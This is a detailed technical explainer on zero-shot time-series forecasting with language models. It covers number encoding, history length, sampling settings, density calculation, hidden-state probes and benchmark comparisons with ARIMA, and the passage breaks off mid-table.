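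GPT-3's context window had room for about 300 observations, so Gruver and colleagues could give it only the latest part of the two longest Darts series, a sunspot record with 705 observations and a heart-rate recording with 900. Larger windows have made it much less necessary to choose between precision and history. At four tokens per step, a window of 200,000 tokens would hold 50,000 observations. For current models, the more important question is whether more history improves their forecasts.

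### Steps, reserved tokens and faulty output

The interval between steps determines how much calendar time a history of a given length covers. Three hundred observations span five hours at one per minute, twelve and a half days at one per hour, and about ten months at one per day. Gruver and colleagues reduced a minute-by-minute traffic index for Istanbul to hourly values, which left 267 observations for two weeks. They also reduced hourly Turkish electricity data for 2022, which would have taken more than 8,700 steps, to 366 daily values.

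A longer interval between values fits more cycles into the prompt but removes patterns shorter than the interval. The daily electricity series can show the difference between weekdays and weekends but not the evening peak. A longer interval also leaves fewer values to forecast, since the next week takes 168 hourly values or seven daily ones. A forecaster who needs only weekly totals has little reason to generate hourly values.

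If the history is too long, the program drops the oldest observations. For GPT-3 on Monash, Gruver and colleagues kept at most 500. The released code computes $a$ and $b$ before it shortens the history, so an old peak can still affect the scale after it has been dropped from the prompt. This keeps the scale stable when the window changes, but the bins can be unnecessarily wide for a series that has since settled at a low level.

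The program also has to limit how many tokens the model generates. The released code multiplies the average number of tokens per step in the history by the number of steps to forecast. The resulting limit can be too low for a rising series. The airline history averages 3.2 tokens per step with $\alpha=0.95$, but every value above 148 takes four, so a limit of exactly 32 tokens would cut off a ten-step forecast after eight steps.

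When the output is too long, the code keeps only the first $H$ values. When the code cannot read part of the output, it keeps the values before that point, or discards the whole continuation if the first value is unreadable. If the result is too short, the code by default repeats the last value to fill the gap. A stricter setting rejects the continuation instead.

The default treatment always returns a forecast of the right length, but a flat ending can be badly wrong for a seasonal series. The average error alone doesn't show whether the model's seasonal forecast was wrong or its output just stopped early, so comparisons of settings should also count how many continuations needed filling. A setting with longer numbers may do worse only because its output ran out of tokens.

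LLMPred, the method in *Univariate to Multivariate*, discards incomplete output, such as a number that breaks off after the decimal point ("3.") or a multivariate row that is missing a variable. Each forecast is as long as its input history, so half of the 4,096-token window of Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B is available for output. With several variables in one prompt, the two models reached that limit at five variables for a 96-step forecast and at nine for a 48-step forecast. Beyond the limit they often repeated themselves or produced noise, so the study used at most six variables and 96 steps.

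### Choosing the settings

Gruver and colleagues did not use one set of scaling parameters for everything.

| Test | Model | α | β | How they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts | GPT-3 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99 | 0, 0.15, 0.3 or 0.5 | Validation likelihood |
| Darts | LLaMA-2 | 0.99 | 0.3 | Fixed in advance |
| Darts | GPT-4 | 0.3 | No shift | Fixed in advance |
| Monash | GPT-3 | 0.9 | 0 | Fixed in advance |
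| Artificial series | GPT-3 | 0.1 | No shift | Fixed in advance |

For GPT-3 on Darts, the search also covered two and three decimals, making 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations per series. To compare them, the program holds back the end of the known history as a validation period of the same length as the test period. If a series has 100 observations and the last 20 are the test period, the program gives the model observations 1 to 60 and computes the likelihood of observations 61 to 80 under each combination. It then forecasts the test period with the combination that gave the highest likelihood. If the known history is shorter than two test periods, its second half becomes the validation period.

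A wider bin is more likely to contain the true value, so the program compares settings by density, which is the probability of the correct bin divided by its width in the original units. A probability of 0.10 on a bin 0.468 wide gives a density of 0.214. Adding a third decimal narrows the bin to 0.0468, so a probability of 0.01 gives the same density. Without dividing by width, the search would nearly always select the coarsest setting.

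The search does not change the language model's parameters, but it does use the series being forecast. This is normal practice, and the conventional methods in the same tests had their own search grids. LLMTime's GPT-3 results on Darts therefore include some fitting to each series, whereas its results on Monash do not.

In their code repository, Gruver and colleagues write that performance is "not too sensitive" to the scaling parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ or to the choice between shifting and only dividing. They recommend $\alpha=0.95$ and $\beta=0.3$ with the shift. They add that tuning often improves the likelihood of the test data but does not necessarily give better samples. The 32 trials may therefore bring no benefit to someone who only wants a point forecast.

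In the paper, by contrast, Gruver and colleagues call correct preprocessing "extremely important" and warn that mistakes can make the predictions unusable. This is compatible with the repository's advice if the two refer to different things. Preprocessing also includes the digit format and the decision to rescale at all. The repository's advice is about the exact parameters once someone has made these decisions sensibly.

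There is little published evidence for either statement. Gruver and colleagues do not report how the error varies across the 32 combinations, and their comparison with PromptCast does not isolate the effect of scaling. Their experiments used values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.99, which suggests that quite different values can work. But the models and data changed along with $\alpha$, so this is weak evidence about any one series. A forecaster should probably always rescale and can start from the recommended values, but should check $\alpha$ and $\beta$ when the series is likely to leave its past range.

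### Longer horizons and longer histories

Gruver and colleagues ran LLMTime with LLaMA-2 70B on the five datasets of the Informer benchmark, using horizons of 96 and 192 steps. LLMTime was competitive overall at both horizons, but did slightly worse relative to the other methods at 192 steps, mainly because of the electricity and traffic data. It was the best method on some datasets and the worst on others.

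Some of the decline at the longer horizon could come from the test setup, although errors usually grow with the horizon for any forecaster. The test period was the last 96 or 192 steps of each series, so the longer forecasts started earlier and covered partly different outcomes. They also took up more of the window, which left less room for history.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, varied the length of the history instead. They gave GPT-4o the last 384, 576 or 768 steps and took the median of five continuations as the forecast. The datasets were daily exchange rates, weather readings taken every 10 minutes, and ETTm2, which contains measurements taken from an electrical transformer every 15 minutes.

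They tested four prompts. One followed LLMTime, and another used the position-and-value pairs of LLM Processes, shortened so that the model answered for all steps at once. A third asked the model to describe how it would make the forecast in up to five sentences before giving the numbers. The last cut the history into examples, each showing a stretch of the series and what came next. It had one example for a history of 384 steps, two for 576 and three for 768. The table shows the MAE on normalised data for the three history lengths in order.

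| Prompt | ETTm2 | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime | 0.232 → 0.274 → 0.330 | 0.360 → 0.332 → 0.381 | 0.188 → 0.194 → 0.208 |
| Position-and-value pairs | 0.286 → 0.306 → 0.247 | 0.344 → 0.334 → 0.417 | 0.204 → 0.190 → 0.191 |
| Description first | 0.282 → 0.373 → 0.294 | 0.365 → 0.330 → 0.408 | 0.195 → 0.222 → 0.183 |
| Examples from the history | 0.293 → 0.268 → 0.256 | 0.330 → 0.329 → 0.323 | 0.192 → 0.221 → 0.236 |

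With the LLMTime prompt, doubling the history from 384 to 768 steps raised the error on ETTm2 by 42%. This is surprising, because the longer history covered eight days instead of four and so contained twice as many daily cycles. The error on the other two datasets also rose, but by much less.

With the other prompts, longer histories did not always increase the error. Of the twelve combinations of prompt and dataset, seven had a higher error at 768 steps than at 384, and five had a lower error. As the history grew, the error of the prompt with examples fell steadily on ETTm2 and slightly on exchange rates, but rose on weather. The other three prompts did best on exchange rates with the middle length.

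The best prompt also depends on the length. On ETTm2, LLMTime's format had the lowest error of the four prompts at 384 steps and the highest at 768.

Park and colleagues tested only the final stretch of each dataset, so these figures come from just 7 forecasts for ETTm2, 8 for exchange rates and 21 for weather. They report no confidence intervals for the language models. In their tests, changing one sampling setting moved the ETTm2 error from 0.232 to 0.283, about half as much as doubling the history did. The 42% increase could therefore be partly chance, but it is still enough to reject the assumption that more history reliably helps GPT-4o.

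Tests on artificial data gave a similar result. Park and colleagues built periodic series from sine waves and increased the number of past periods in the prompt. The language models improved slightly, while a linear forecaster trained only on the same history improved much more. More periods should make a repeating pattern easier to identify, so the models seem to make poor use of the additional examples.

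A forecaster should therefore treat the length of the history as a setting to test, like $\alpha$ or the number of decimals. The validation procedure that LLMTime uses for scaling would also work for this. Filling a large window just because there is room uses more tokens and may well make the forecast worse.

### Splitting a series before writing it

Scaling changes how a program writes each value but does not change the shape of the series. LLMPred also changes the shape by splitting the series into a smooth part, which contains the trend and slow cycles, and a rough part, which contains the fast fluctuations. The language model forecasts each part from its own prompt, and the program adds the two forecasts together. *Univariate to Multivariate* argues that a model can follow the slow pattern more easily without noise interrupting it.

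LLMPred uses a low-pass filter to separate the parts. For each variable it tries several cut-off frequencies and picks the one that minimises

$$m=w\cdot\mathrm{MSE}(x,x_{\text{smooth}})+(1-w)\cdot\frac{1}{\cos(x,x_{\text{rough}})},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and the cosine measures how closely the rough part follows the ups and downs of the original, regardless of their size. The weight $w$ balances the two. A high $w$ favours a smooth part that stays close to the original, which requires a higher cut-off.

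The study tested weights from 0.4 to 0.8 with Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek 7B on two datasets. Errors for both parts fell as the weight rose, and the study used 0.7. At that weight, the cut-off was between 10 and 15 hertz, assuming 100 observations per second, so cycles longer than about seven to ten steps went into the smooth part. Some of the drop in error reflects an easier task rather than better forecasting, because a higher cut-off leaves less variation in the rough part.

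It is more useful to compare the recombined forecast with a forecast from the original series. The table gives the change in squared error due to splitting, calculated from the study's results. Negative numbers mean that splitting reduced the error.

| Dataset | Interval | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 2 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 1 hour | −12% | +10% | −4% |
| ETTh2 | 1 hour | +27% | +37% | +23% |
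| Electricity | 1 hour | −4% | +26% | 0% |
| ETTm1 | 15 minutes | −38% | −40% | −45% |
| ETTm2 | 15 minutes | −27% | −19% | −15% |
| Weather | 10 minutes | −16% | 0% | −23% |

The study reports an average reduction of 14.4%, but the plain average of these 18 changes is only about 7%. Neither figure describes the results well, because the effect depends strongly on the dataset. Splitting never made the forecast worse on the three datasets with short intervals, and it cut the error by around 40% on ETTm1. On the hourly datasets, it made the forecast worse in five of nine cases.

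The contrast is especially clear in ETTh2 and ETTm2, which record the same transformer at different intervals. Splitting hurt all three models on the hourly version and helped all three on the 15-minute version, possibly because the cut-off is set in steps rather than hours. At 15-minute intervals, ten steps are two and a half hours, and fluctuations faster than that may be mostly noise. In hourly data, ten steps are ten hours, so the filter also removes part of the daily pattern, such as a sharp morning rise, from the smooth part. This explanation is a guess, because the study did not vary the interval on its own, but filtering both versions at the same number of hours would be an easy way to test it.

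LLMPred's scaling is coarser than LLMTime's. LLMPred divides the values by the largest absolute value, then halves the results and adds 0.5 to remove minus signs. With two decimals, the airline values from 1949 would fall into bins almost 3 units wide, about six times as wide as with LLMTime's recommended settings, and 118 and 119 would become the same number. No scaled past value would exceed 1, so the prompt would contain no example of a number passing that limit. This matters less for the rough part, which stays close to zero, than for a smooth part with a rising trend.

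The complete method also corrects the language model's forecasts. For the smooth part, it trains a small neural network, which lowered the squared error by 22.7% on average but raised the error of DeepSeek 7B on the weather data from 0.05 to 0.11. For the rough part, LLMPred rescales and shifts the forecast so that its mean and standard deviation match those of the history.

The comparison in the table is better evidence of what an unmodified language model can do than LLMPred's final results, which also depend on a trained network. Splitting alone looks worth trying on noisy data with short intervals if a validation period confirms the gain, but it doubles the number of series the model has to read and continue. Smoothing the history without forecasting the removed part would avoid the extra prompt, but Park and colleagues found that this, too, helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

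## Sampling many continuations and turning them into a forecast

With α = 0.95 and β = 0.3, the first ten airline values become "23, 35, 65, 59, 42, 72, 100, 100, 74, 38,". The model continues this string one token at a time. The program may draw a 2, then a 6 and then a comma, which completes the number 26. Undoing the scaling turns 26 into about 113.6 thousand passengers. The numbers for all steps of the horizon form one sample path.

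The draws are random, so a second run will usually give a different path, and a forecast needs many paths.

### Temperature and top-p

Two common settings change the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of $\tau$ raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Nucleus sampling keeps just enough of the most likely tokens for their combined probability to reach a limit called top-p, then drops the rest. The table shows both for an invented set of probabilities for the first digit of the next airline value.

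| Next digit | Original probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.526 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.158 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0 |

Both settings make unusual digits rarer, which reduces strange jumps in a path but also makes the forecast look more certain. With top-p at 0.9, a jump to which the model assigns a 5% probability never appears, however many paths the program draws.

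Sampling at temperature $\tau$ multiplies the standard deviation of a bell-shaped distribution over whole numbers by $\sqrt{\tau}$. At a temperature of 0.7, an interval meant to contain 80% of outcomes would contain only about 72%, even if the original probabilities were right. Applying the temperature digit by digit gives only roughly this result, but it usually still narrows the interval.

At a temperature close to zero, the program takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. This does not always produce the most likely number. Suppose the first digit of a two-digit number is 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. After a 1, all ten digits are equally likely, and after a 2, the next digit is always 0. The most likely number is 20, with probability 0.4, while each number from 10 to 19 has probability 0.06. Greedy decoding picks 1 first, so it cannot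 produce 20.

Gruver and colleagues used different settings for different models.

| Model | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.7 | Not stated |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, chosen by search | 0.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Gruver and colleagues add in their code repository that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct seems to need a lower temperature, such as 0.3. They do not report how the error changes with temperature for any of these models, so the table only records what they used and is not evidence for particular values.

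### Keeping the output numerical

A language model can continue a list of numbers with a word, a line break or an explanation. One way to prevent this is to set the probability of every token except digits, separators and perhaps a minus sign to zero before each draw. LLMTime uses a weaker version that many interfaces offer, called logit bias, which adds a chosen amount to the scores of particular tokens.

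Instead of blocking text that is not part of a number, one can let the model write freely and discard any output that is not a number, as Requeima and colleagues do. The two methods can give different forecasts. Suppose the first digit is equally likely to be 1 or 2. After a 1 the model always completes a number, but after a 2 it produces words half the time. Blocking the words leaves the two digits equally likely. Discarding failed outputs removes half of those that start with 2, so two thirds of the remaining numbers start with 1.

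The difference is small if the model rarely breaks the format. It matters more when a forecaster discards many outputs, because the remaining paths may not be typical of what the model would have predicted.

### From paths to a median and quantiles

LLMTime typically samples 20 continuations of the series. At each future step, the program sorts the 20 values and takes the median as the point forecast. The 10th and 90th percentiles of those values form a band that should contain about 80% of outcomes.

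The line of medians may not look like any of the sampled paths. Suppose there are five paths for a shop's sales over five days. Each path has four days at 10 and one at 50, and the peak falls on a different day in each path. The median is 10 on every day, so the forecast is a flat line even though every path has a peak. The medians add up to 50, while every path adds up to 90.

The flat line is still the right forecast if each day is scored by absolute error, but not if someone needs the weekly total, the highest value or the chance of running out of stock. For these, the program should calculate the quantity within each path and then take the median or quantile of the results.

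Twenty paths are enough to estimate the median reasonably well, but not extreme quantiles. If the distribution is bell-shaped, the median of 20 draws has a standard error of a little over a quarter of the standard deviation, compared with a little over half for five draws. But there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that all 20 values fall below the true 95th percentile, in which case the sample doesn't show how much higher that percentile is.

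In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) provide some evidence on how much extra samples help. They used Llama-2 7B to predict the next value of artificial series. Greedy decoding had a mean squared error of 0.0668, while the median of 100 samples had an error of 0.0553, about 17% lower. The mean of 20 to 25 samples had an error of about 0.056, so drawing more helped little. These figures are for one step ahead, and longer forecasts may need more samples because their paths can diverge further.

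Park and colleagues report that a single continuation was much worse than their median of five, though they give no figures. Requeima and colleagues compared their method, which takes the median of its samples, with an earlier one that generates a single estimate. On 100 artificial problems with the same Llama-2 7B model, the average error was 0.836 for their method and 3.137 for the earlier one. They also ordered the examples differently, so sampling may explain only part of the gap.

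### How much the settings matter

Requeima and colleagues tested 16 combinations of temperature and top-p, each ranging from 0.5 to 1.0, with three models on three artificial curves. The mean absolute error (MAE) barely changed in most cases. For Llama-2 7B on an S-shaped curve, for example, it stayed between 0.032 and 0.035. The largest relative change was for Llama-2 70B on a rising wave, where the MAE ranged from 0.065 to 0.083 and was generally higher with more random settings.

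This makes sense for a median, because narrowing a roughly symmetrical distribution pulls in both sides and leaves the middle where it was. The test measured only MAE, so we can learn little from it about the quality of the intervals. Requeima and colleagues did notice occasional extreme values when they left top-p at 1.0.

Park and colleagues found much larger effects with GPT-4o on real data. The table shows the MAE for 192-step forecasts. The first row uses a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.8, which are also LLMTime's settings for GPT-4. Each of the other rows changes one of these two settings.

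| Setting | ETTm2 | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.8 | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.306 | 0.349 | 0.246 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.482 | 0.236 |
| Top-p 1.0 | 0.283 | 0.356 | 0.190 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.391 | 0.202 |
| Top-p 0.1 | 0.282 | 0.370 | 0.190 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.1 more than doubled the error on ETTm2 and raised it by 34% on exchange rates and 25% on weather. This may be because five continuations sampled at such a low temperature are nearly identical, so their median is little better than a single continuation.

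The top-p results do not fit this explanation well. A top-p of 0.1 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.1, so it should often act like a very low temperature. Yet its error on ETTm2 was 0.282 instead of 0.526, and it did better than a top-p of 0.5 on all three datasets. The ETTm2 test had only seven series, with five continuations for each, so chance could explain much of this.

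Several differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. One is that Requeima and colleagues predicted each point separately, which kept an odd value from affecting the next one, as it could in Park and colleagues' long forecasts. A temperature near 1 looks like a reasonable starting point for long forecasts with a chat model, and very low values look risky. Neither study supports fine distinctions, such as between a top-p of 0.8 and 0.9.

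### How an early error carries forward

The model treats each sampled value like any other part of the history. Suppose that values in a series tend to keep 90% of their distance from the average at each step. If the first sampled value is 20 too high, the next three will on average be 18, 16.2 and 14.6 too high, and ten steps later the path will still be about 7 too high. The gap stays at 20 in a series with no pull towards an average, and it widens in a series that grows by a percentage each month.

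Much of this is desirable, because if sales stay high after a good month, the paths should reflect that, and the spread between them should grow with the horizon. In LLMTime's forecast for the airline series, the bands do widen further into the future.

A sampling mistake is harmful when it produces a value that a real series would not contain. If the model writes 740 instead of 74, its input then includes a tenfold jump, and later values may stay at the new level. An early error also carries over within a number, because the program cannot change the first digit after it has drawn the second. Taking the median across paths limits the effect of one bad path. Among 20 paths, a single 740 in place of a 74 raises the mean by about 33 but shifts the median only slightly, if at all.

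Drawing more paths does not remove an error that the paths share. If the model consistently underestimates a trend, every path will err in the same direction, and each low value will make another low value more likely. Park and colleagues mention accumulating errors as a risk for their linear forecasters, which predict half the horizon at a time and feed the result back in. A language model feeds its output back more often, after every token.

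### One joint path or separate points

LLM Processes, the method of Requeima and colleagues, can avoid this feedback. In its independent version, the model predicts each future step from the history alone, without seeing the values it generated for other steps. In its autoregressive version, it adds each sampled value to the prompt before predicting the next, as LLMTime does. For a history $x_{1:T}$, the two versions define these distributions over the horizon:

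$$p_{\text{ind}}=\prod_{h=1}^{H}p(x_{T+h}\mid x_{1:T}),\qquad p_{\text{auto}}=\prod_{h=1}^{H}p(x_{T+h}\mid x_{1:T},\,x_{T+1:T+h-1}).$$

Like separate quantiles, the independent version leaves the dependence between steps unspecified. Suppose sales in each of two months have a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation of their total is 14.1 if the months are independent and 20 if they are perfectly correlated. A shop that plans its stock from the independent version could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

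Requeima and colleagues compared the two versions on three artificial curves with three models. When they sorted the known points by distance from the target, the autoregressive version had a better likelihood for all nine combinations of curve and model. For Mixtral on the S-shaped curve, the negative log likelihood fell from −1.15 to −2.22. (This value can be negative because a density can exceed 1.) But the MAE improved in only four cases and got slightly worse in the other five.

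The likelihood calculation gives the autoregressive version the true values at earlier points, which makes the next value easier to predict. When the model generates a forecast, it has to rely on its own earlier samples instead. The result therefore shows that the model can use nearby values, but not that joint sampling gives more accurate point forecasts.

Joint sampling also makes the forecast depend on the order in which the points are sampled. Requeima and colleagues tried ten random orders, and all of them gave better likelihoods than independent sampling, with fairly small differences between them. Order matters little for a time series, since chronological order is the obvious choice.

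Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, made a related comparison for choosing between options with uncertain rewards. They queried the model repeatedly at a temperature of 0.6, asking about the options either separately or in one prompt. The joint prompt outperformed every other method they tested on the two tasks where the reward depended on text. This is only indirect evidence for forecasting, because the options have no order in time.

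### From digit probabilities to a density

Sample paths are enough to calculate MAE and CRPS, but a likelihood requires the density at the actual outcome. The program can calculate this density from the token probabilities without drawing samples.

Each digit narrows the range of possible values. On the scaled axis, a first decimal digit of 2 selects the range from 0.2 to 0.3, and a second digit of 6 selects the bin from 0.26 to 0.27. With $n$ decimal digits in base $B$, each bin has width $B^{-n}$. The probability $p_k$ of bin $k$ is the product of the probabilities of its digits, each given the digits before it. If the first digit has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.2 given the first, the bin has probability 0.1.

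To turn this into a continuous density, Gruver and colleagues spread each bin's probability evenly over its width. The density is then

$$p(x)=\sum_k p_k\,U_k(x),$$

where $U_k(x)$ equals $B^n$ inside bin $k$ and 0 outside it. Only one bin contains any given $x$, so the sum reduces to $p(x)=p_kB^n$, and

$$\log p(x)=\log p_k+n\log B.$$

With two decimal digits in base 10, a bin probability of 0.1 gives a density of 0.1 × 100 = 10. This is the density on the scaled axis. Each scaled value is $x=(z-b)/a$, where $z$ is the value in the original units, so one original unit covers only $1/a$ of a scaled unit. The density in the original units is therefore

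$$\log p(z)=\log p(x)+\log\left|\frac{dx}{dz}\right|=\log p_k+n\log B-\log a.$$

For the airline series, $a$ = 46.8, so the density is 10/46.8 = 0.214 per thousand passengers. Dividing the bin probability by the bin width of 0.468 gives the same result. The negative log likelihood is 1.54. The offset $b$ does not appear in the calculation because shifting a distribution does not stretch it.

The calculation so far leaves out the comma after the number. Requeima and colleagues point out that the probability of writing 2 and then 6 also covers 260 to 269, 2600 to 2699 and so on, so they include the probability of the token that ends the number. If the comma follows 26 with a probability of 0.9, the bin's probability is 0.09 instead of 0.1, and the density falls to 0.192. To check this method, they drew 1,000 samples at each point and found that a histogram of them looked similar to the calculated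 density.

To score a whole horizon, the program adds up the log densities of the steps. At each step it gives the model the actual earlier values, so an early forecasting error cannot carry forward. Likelihood therefore evaluates one-step-ahead predictions, whereas MAE and CRPS evaluate paths the model generated on its own. This may be one reason why, as Gruver and colleagues note, tuning the settings by likelihood does not necessarily improve the samples.

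### Correcting for words and other tokens

The digit probabilities above add up to 1 only if the model cannot write anything else. If tokens outside the numerical format have a total probability of $m$, the allowed tokens share the remaining $1-m$. The probability of a digit, given that the next token is an allowed one, is

$$\tilde p=\frac{p}{1-m},\qquad \log\tilde p=\log p-\log(1-m).$$

If the digit 2 has a raw probability of 0.4 and non-numerical tokens have 0.2 in total, the corrected probability is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The program repeats the correction at every token.

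Gruver and colleagues give the same final formula, which is correct, but two intermediate lines of their derivation are wrong. One line has $1/\tilde p=m+1/p$, which would give 0.370 in this example, and the next has $\tilde p=(1/p-m)^{-1}$, which would give 0.435.

For GPT-3 the correction was approximate, because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens at each position. Gruver and colleagues could add up the probabilities of the non-numerical tokens among those five, but not of any others. If the five included only 0.15 of the true 0.2 probability on non-numerical tokens, the corrected probability would be 0.471 instead of 0.5. On its own, this approximation makes LLMTime's likelihoods look slightly worse than they are.

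### What shapes the digits can represent

A density built from digits can take shapes other than a bell curve. If 2 and 7 are both likely first digits and the ones between them are not, the forecast has two peaks. A forecaster limited to a single bell curve would put much of its probability between those peaks.

Gruver and colleagues tested this flexibility by training small neural networks to write numbers digit by digit. They used three distributions: an exponential one, a mixture of a uniform and a heavy-tailed distribution, and the errors of a classical forecasting model on monthly milk production. Each model had only 200 training samples. They compared the digit-based models with alternatives that included a single Laplace distribution, a mixture of Gaussians, and a flat set of bins whose width they tuned. They scored the results by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability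 would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The digit-based models matched or beat the alternatives.

The test shows that writing digits is a good way to represent awkward distributions, and that fitting them does not need much data. But the small networks learned from samples of the distribution they had to reproduce, so the test does not show that a model trained on text assigns the right probabilities to a new series. Requeima and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They gave data from a process with two branches to an unmodified Llama-3 70B, and its predictions followed both branches.

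### Getting the distribution without sampling

Digit probabilities can also answer some questions exactly. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, show how to find the probability that a number exceeds a threshold by following only the threshold's own digits. For two-digit numbers and a threshold of 26,

$$P(Y>26)=P(\text{first digit}>2)+P(\text{first digit}=2)\,P(\text{second digit}>6\mid 2).$$

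In the earlier example, first digits above 2 have a total probability of 0.35, and a first digit of 2 has a probability of 0.5. If a second digit above 6 has a probability of 0.3 after a 2, the probability of exceeding the threshold is 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. The model has to run only once, on the string that contains the threshold. A similar search, one digit at a time, finds any quantile.

The method requires every number to have the same number of digits, with leading zeros where necessary, whereas numbers in LLMTime's format vary in length. Yan and colleagues also tested their method on models that they had trained further on numerical tasks. The arithmetic would work for an unmodified model with fixed-width input, but that does not guarantee accurate forecasts.

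The calculation covers only the next value. The distribution for a later step depends on every sequence of values that could come before it, and there are far too many to list. One could sample the earlier steps, calculate the exact distribution of the next value after each sampled path, and average these distributions. This should give smoother quantiles than 20 individual values.

Piskorz and colleagues forecast without generating any digits. As a language model reads the history, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, from which it derives the next token. Piskorz and colleagues took the hidden states of the last eight layers of Llama-2 7B at the final comma and trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict the distribution of the next value from them. One part of a probe predicts the order of magnitude, and another predicts the value within that order. The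 training targets came from 100 samples per series, so the method can reduce sampling only after a lot of it has been done for training.

The probes identified the correct order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. On artificial data, their 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the language model's samples. When predicting the actual next value, the probe for the mean had a squared error of 0.0562, almost the same as the 0.0555 from averaging 100 samples. The probe took 0.034 seconds per series, compared with 1.59 seconds to generate a single sample.

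The results were weaker on data unlike the training data. Piskorz and colleagues repeated the test on real series from Darts and Monash, again with 90% intervals.

| What the probe learned from | Share of the language model's samples inside its 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Other series from the same datasets | 88.5% |
| Other real datasets | 82.1% |
| Artificial series only | 67.7% |

These percentages measure how well the probe reproduces the language model's own distribution. A probe could reproduce that distribution perfectly and still give poor intervals for the real outcome if the language model itself is overconfident. The method also forecasts only one step ahead and requires a new probe for each language model.

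The experiment suggests that much of the information about the next number, including its uncertainty, is present before the model writes the first digit. The probes are most promising for forecasters who have many similar series and need only the next value.

### What commercial interfaces allow

Probes need access to a model's hidden states, which in practice requires downloadable weights. The density calculation needs token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces no longer provide. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user said to expect the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" from much of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). GPT-5.1 did return some logprobs.

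Some models also don't let users change the temperature. Developers have reported that GPT-5 accepts only a value of 1, although GPT-5.2 appears to accept other values and return token probabilities when reasoning is turned off. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, the supported settings depend on the model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A forecaster therefore has to check which settings the exact model supports before planning an experiment.

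Token probabilities would also mean something different for a reasoning model. Such a model writes a chain of intermediate text $r$ before its answer $y$, so its overall distribution is

$$p(y)=\sum_r p(r)\,p(y\mid r).$$

The digit probabilities in one reply give only $p(y\mid r)$, the distribution of the forecast $y$ given the reasoning $r$ in that reply. If the model has just written that sales will be 267, the digits 267 may have a probability close to 1, even though another run would have reached a different number. Repeating the whole query captures this variation, but the model has to generate the reasoning each time.

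If an interface doesn't return token probabilities, a user can still collect complete replies and calculate medians and quantiles from them, but cannot choose scaling settings by likelihood, which is how LLMTime chose them for GPT-3.

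## Accuracy on standard benchmarks

In 2023, Gruver and colleagues tested LLMTime on three public collections of time series.

| Collection | Data used | Language models | Alternatives | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts | 8 single series | GPT-3, LLaMA-2 70B | ARIMA, a Gaussian process, three neural networks, PromptCast | Last 20% of each series |
| Monash | 19 of 30 datasets | GPT-3, LLaMA-2 70B | 12 methods with published results | The horizon set for each dataset |
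| Informer | 5 of 6 datasets | LLaMA-2 70B | Informer, Reformer, Autoformer, FEDformer | Last 96 or 192 steps |

ARIMA is a classical statistical method that predicts each value from recent values and recent forecast errors. The four alternatives in the last row adapt the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to long numerical series.

Gruver and colleagues limited their tests partly because of cost. Monash contains more than 400,000 series, so they kept only datasets with few enough series to be affordable and horizons short enough for the context window. (They report 19 datasets but list 18.) On Informer, they left out GPT-3 and scored only the last window of each series, although researchers normally slide the window through the whole test period. The last windows still contain many values, since the traffic dataset alone has 862 variables. But all the forecasts for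 a dataset start at the same moment, so one unusual week can affect all of them.

LLMTime ranked first or second on MAE in each collection. On Darts, it also had the best average likelihood and CRPS, and it beat the alternatives on almost every individual series. Gruver and colleagues present most of these scores in charts, so the exact numbers below come from later re-tests.

The Darts series suit LLMTime well because they are short. The airline series, for example, has 144 monthly values, which leaves 115 for training after the last 20% is set aside. That is very little data for a neural network trained from scratch. Gruver and colleagues attribute LLMTime's strong likelihoods partly to the short series, and they found that its lead grew when every method received only a fraction of the history. This is an advantage for someone with a short history, but the results are weak evidence of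 how LLMTime performs on series with thousands of observations.

The ARIMA search was also restricted to versions that used at least 12 past values and modelled changes in the series (or changes in those changes) instead of its level. This excluded the simplest version, which repeats the last value and is notoriously hard to beat on share prices.

### Re-tests against ARIMA

Cao and Wang (2024), in *An Evaluation of Standard Statistical Models and LLMs on Time Series Forecasting*, compared LLMTime with ARIMA on the eight Darts series and ten Monash datasets. OpenAI had already withdrawn text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 used in the original work, so Cao and Wang ran LLMTime on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. ARIMA had the lower squared error on 13 of the 18 datasets, including seven of the eight Darts series.

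Yin and colleagues later published results for both methods on the same eight series, and the gap between the methods is much smaller in theirs. The table gives LLMTime's squared error divided by ARIMA's, calculated from each set of results. Numbers above 1 mean ARIMA did better.

| Darts series | Cao and Wang | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Australian beer | 0.6 | 0.5 |
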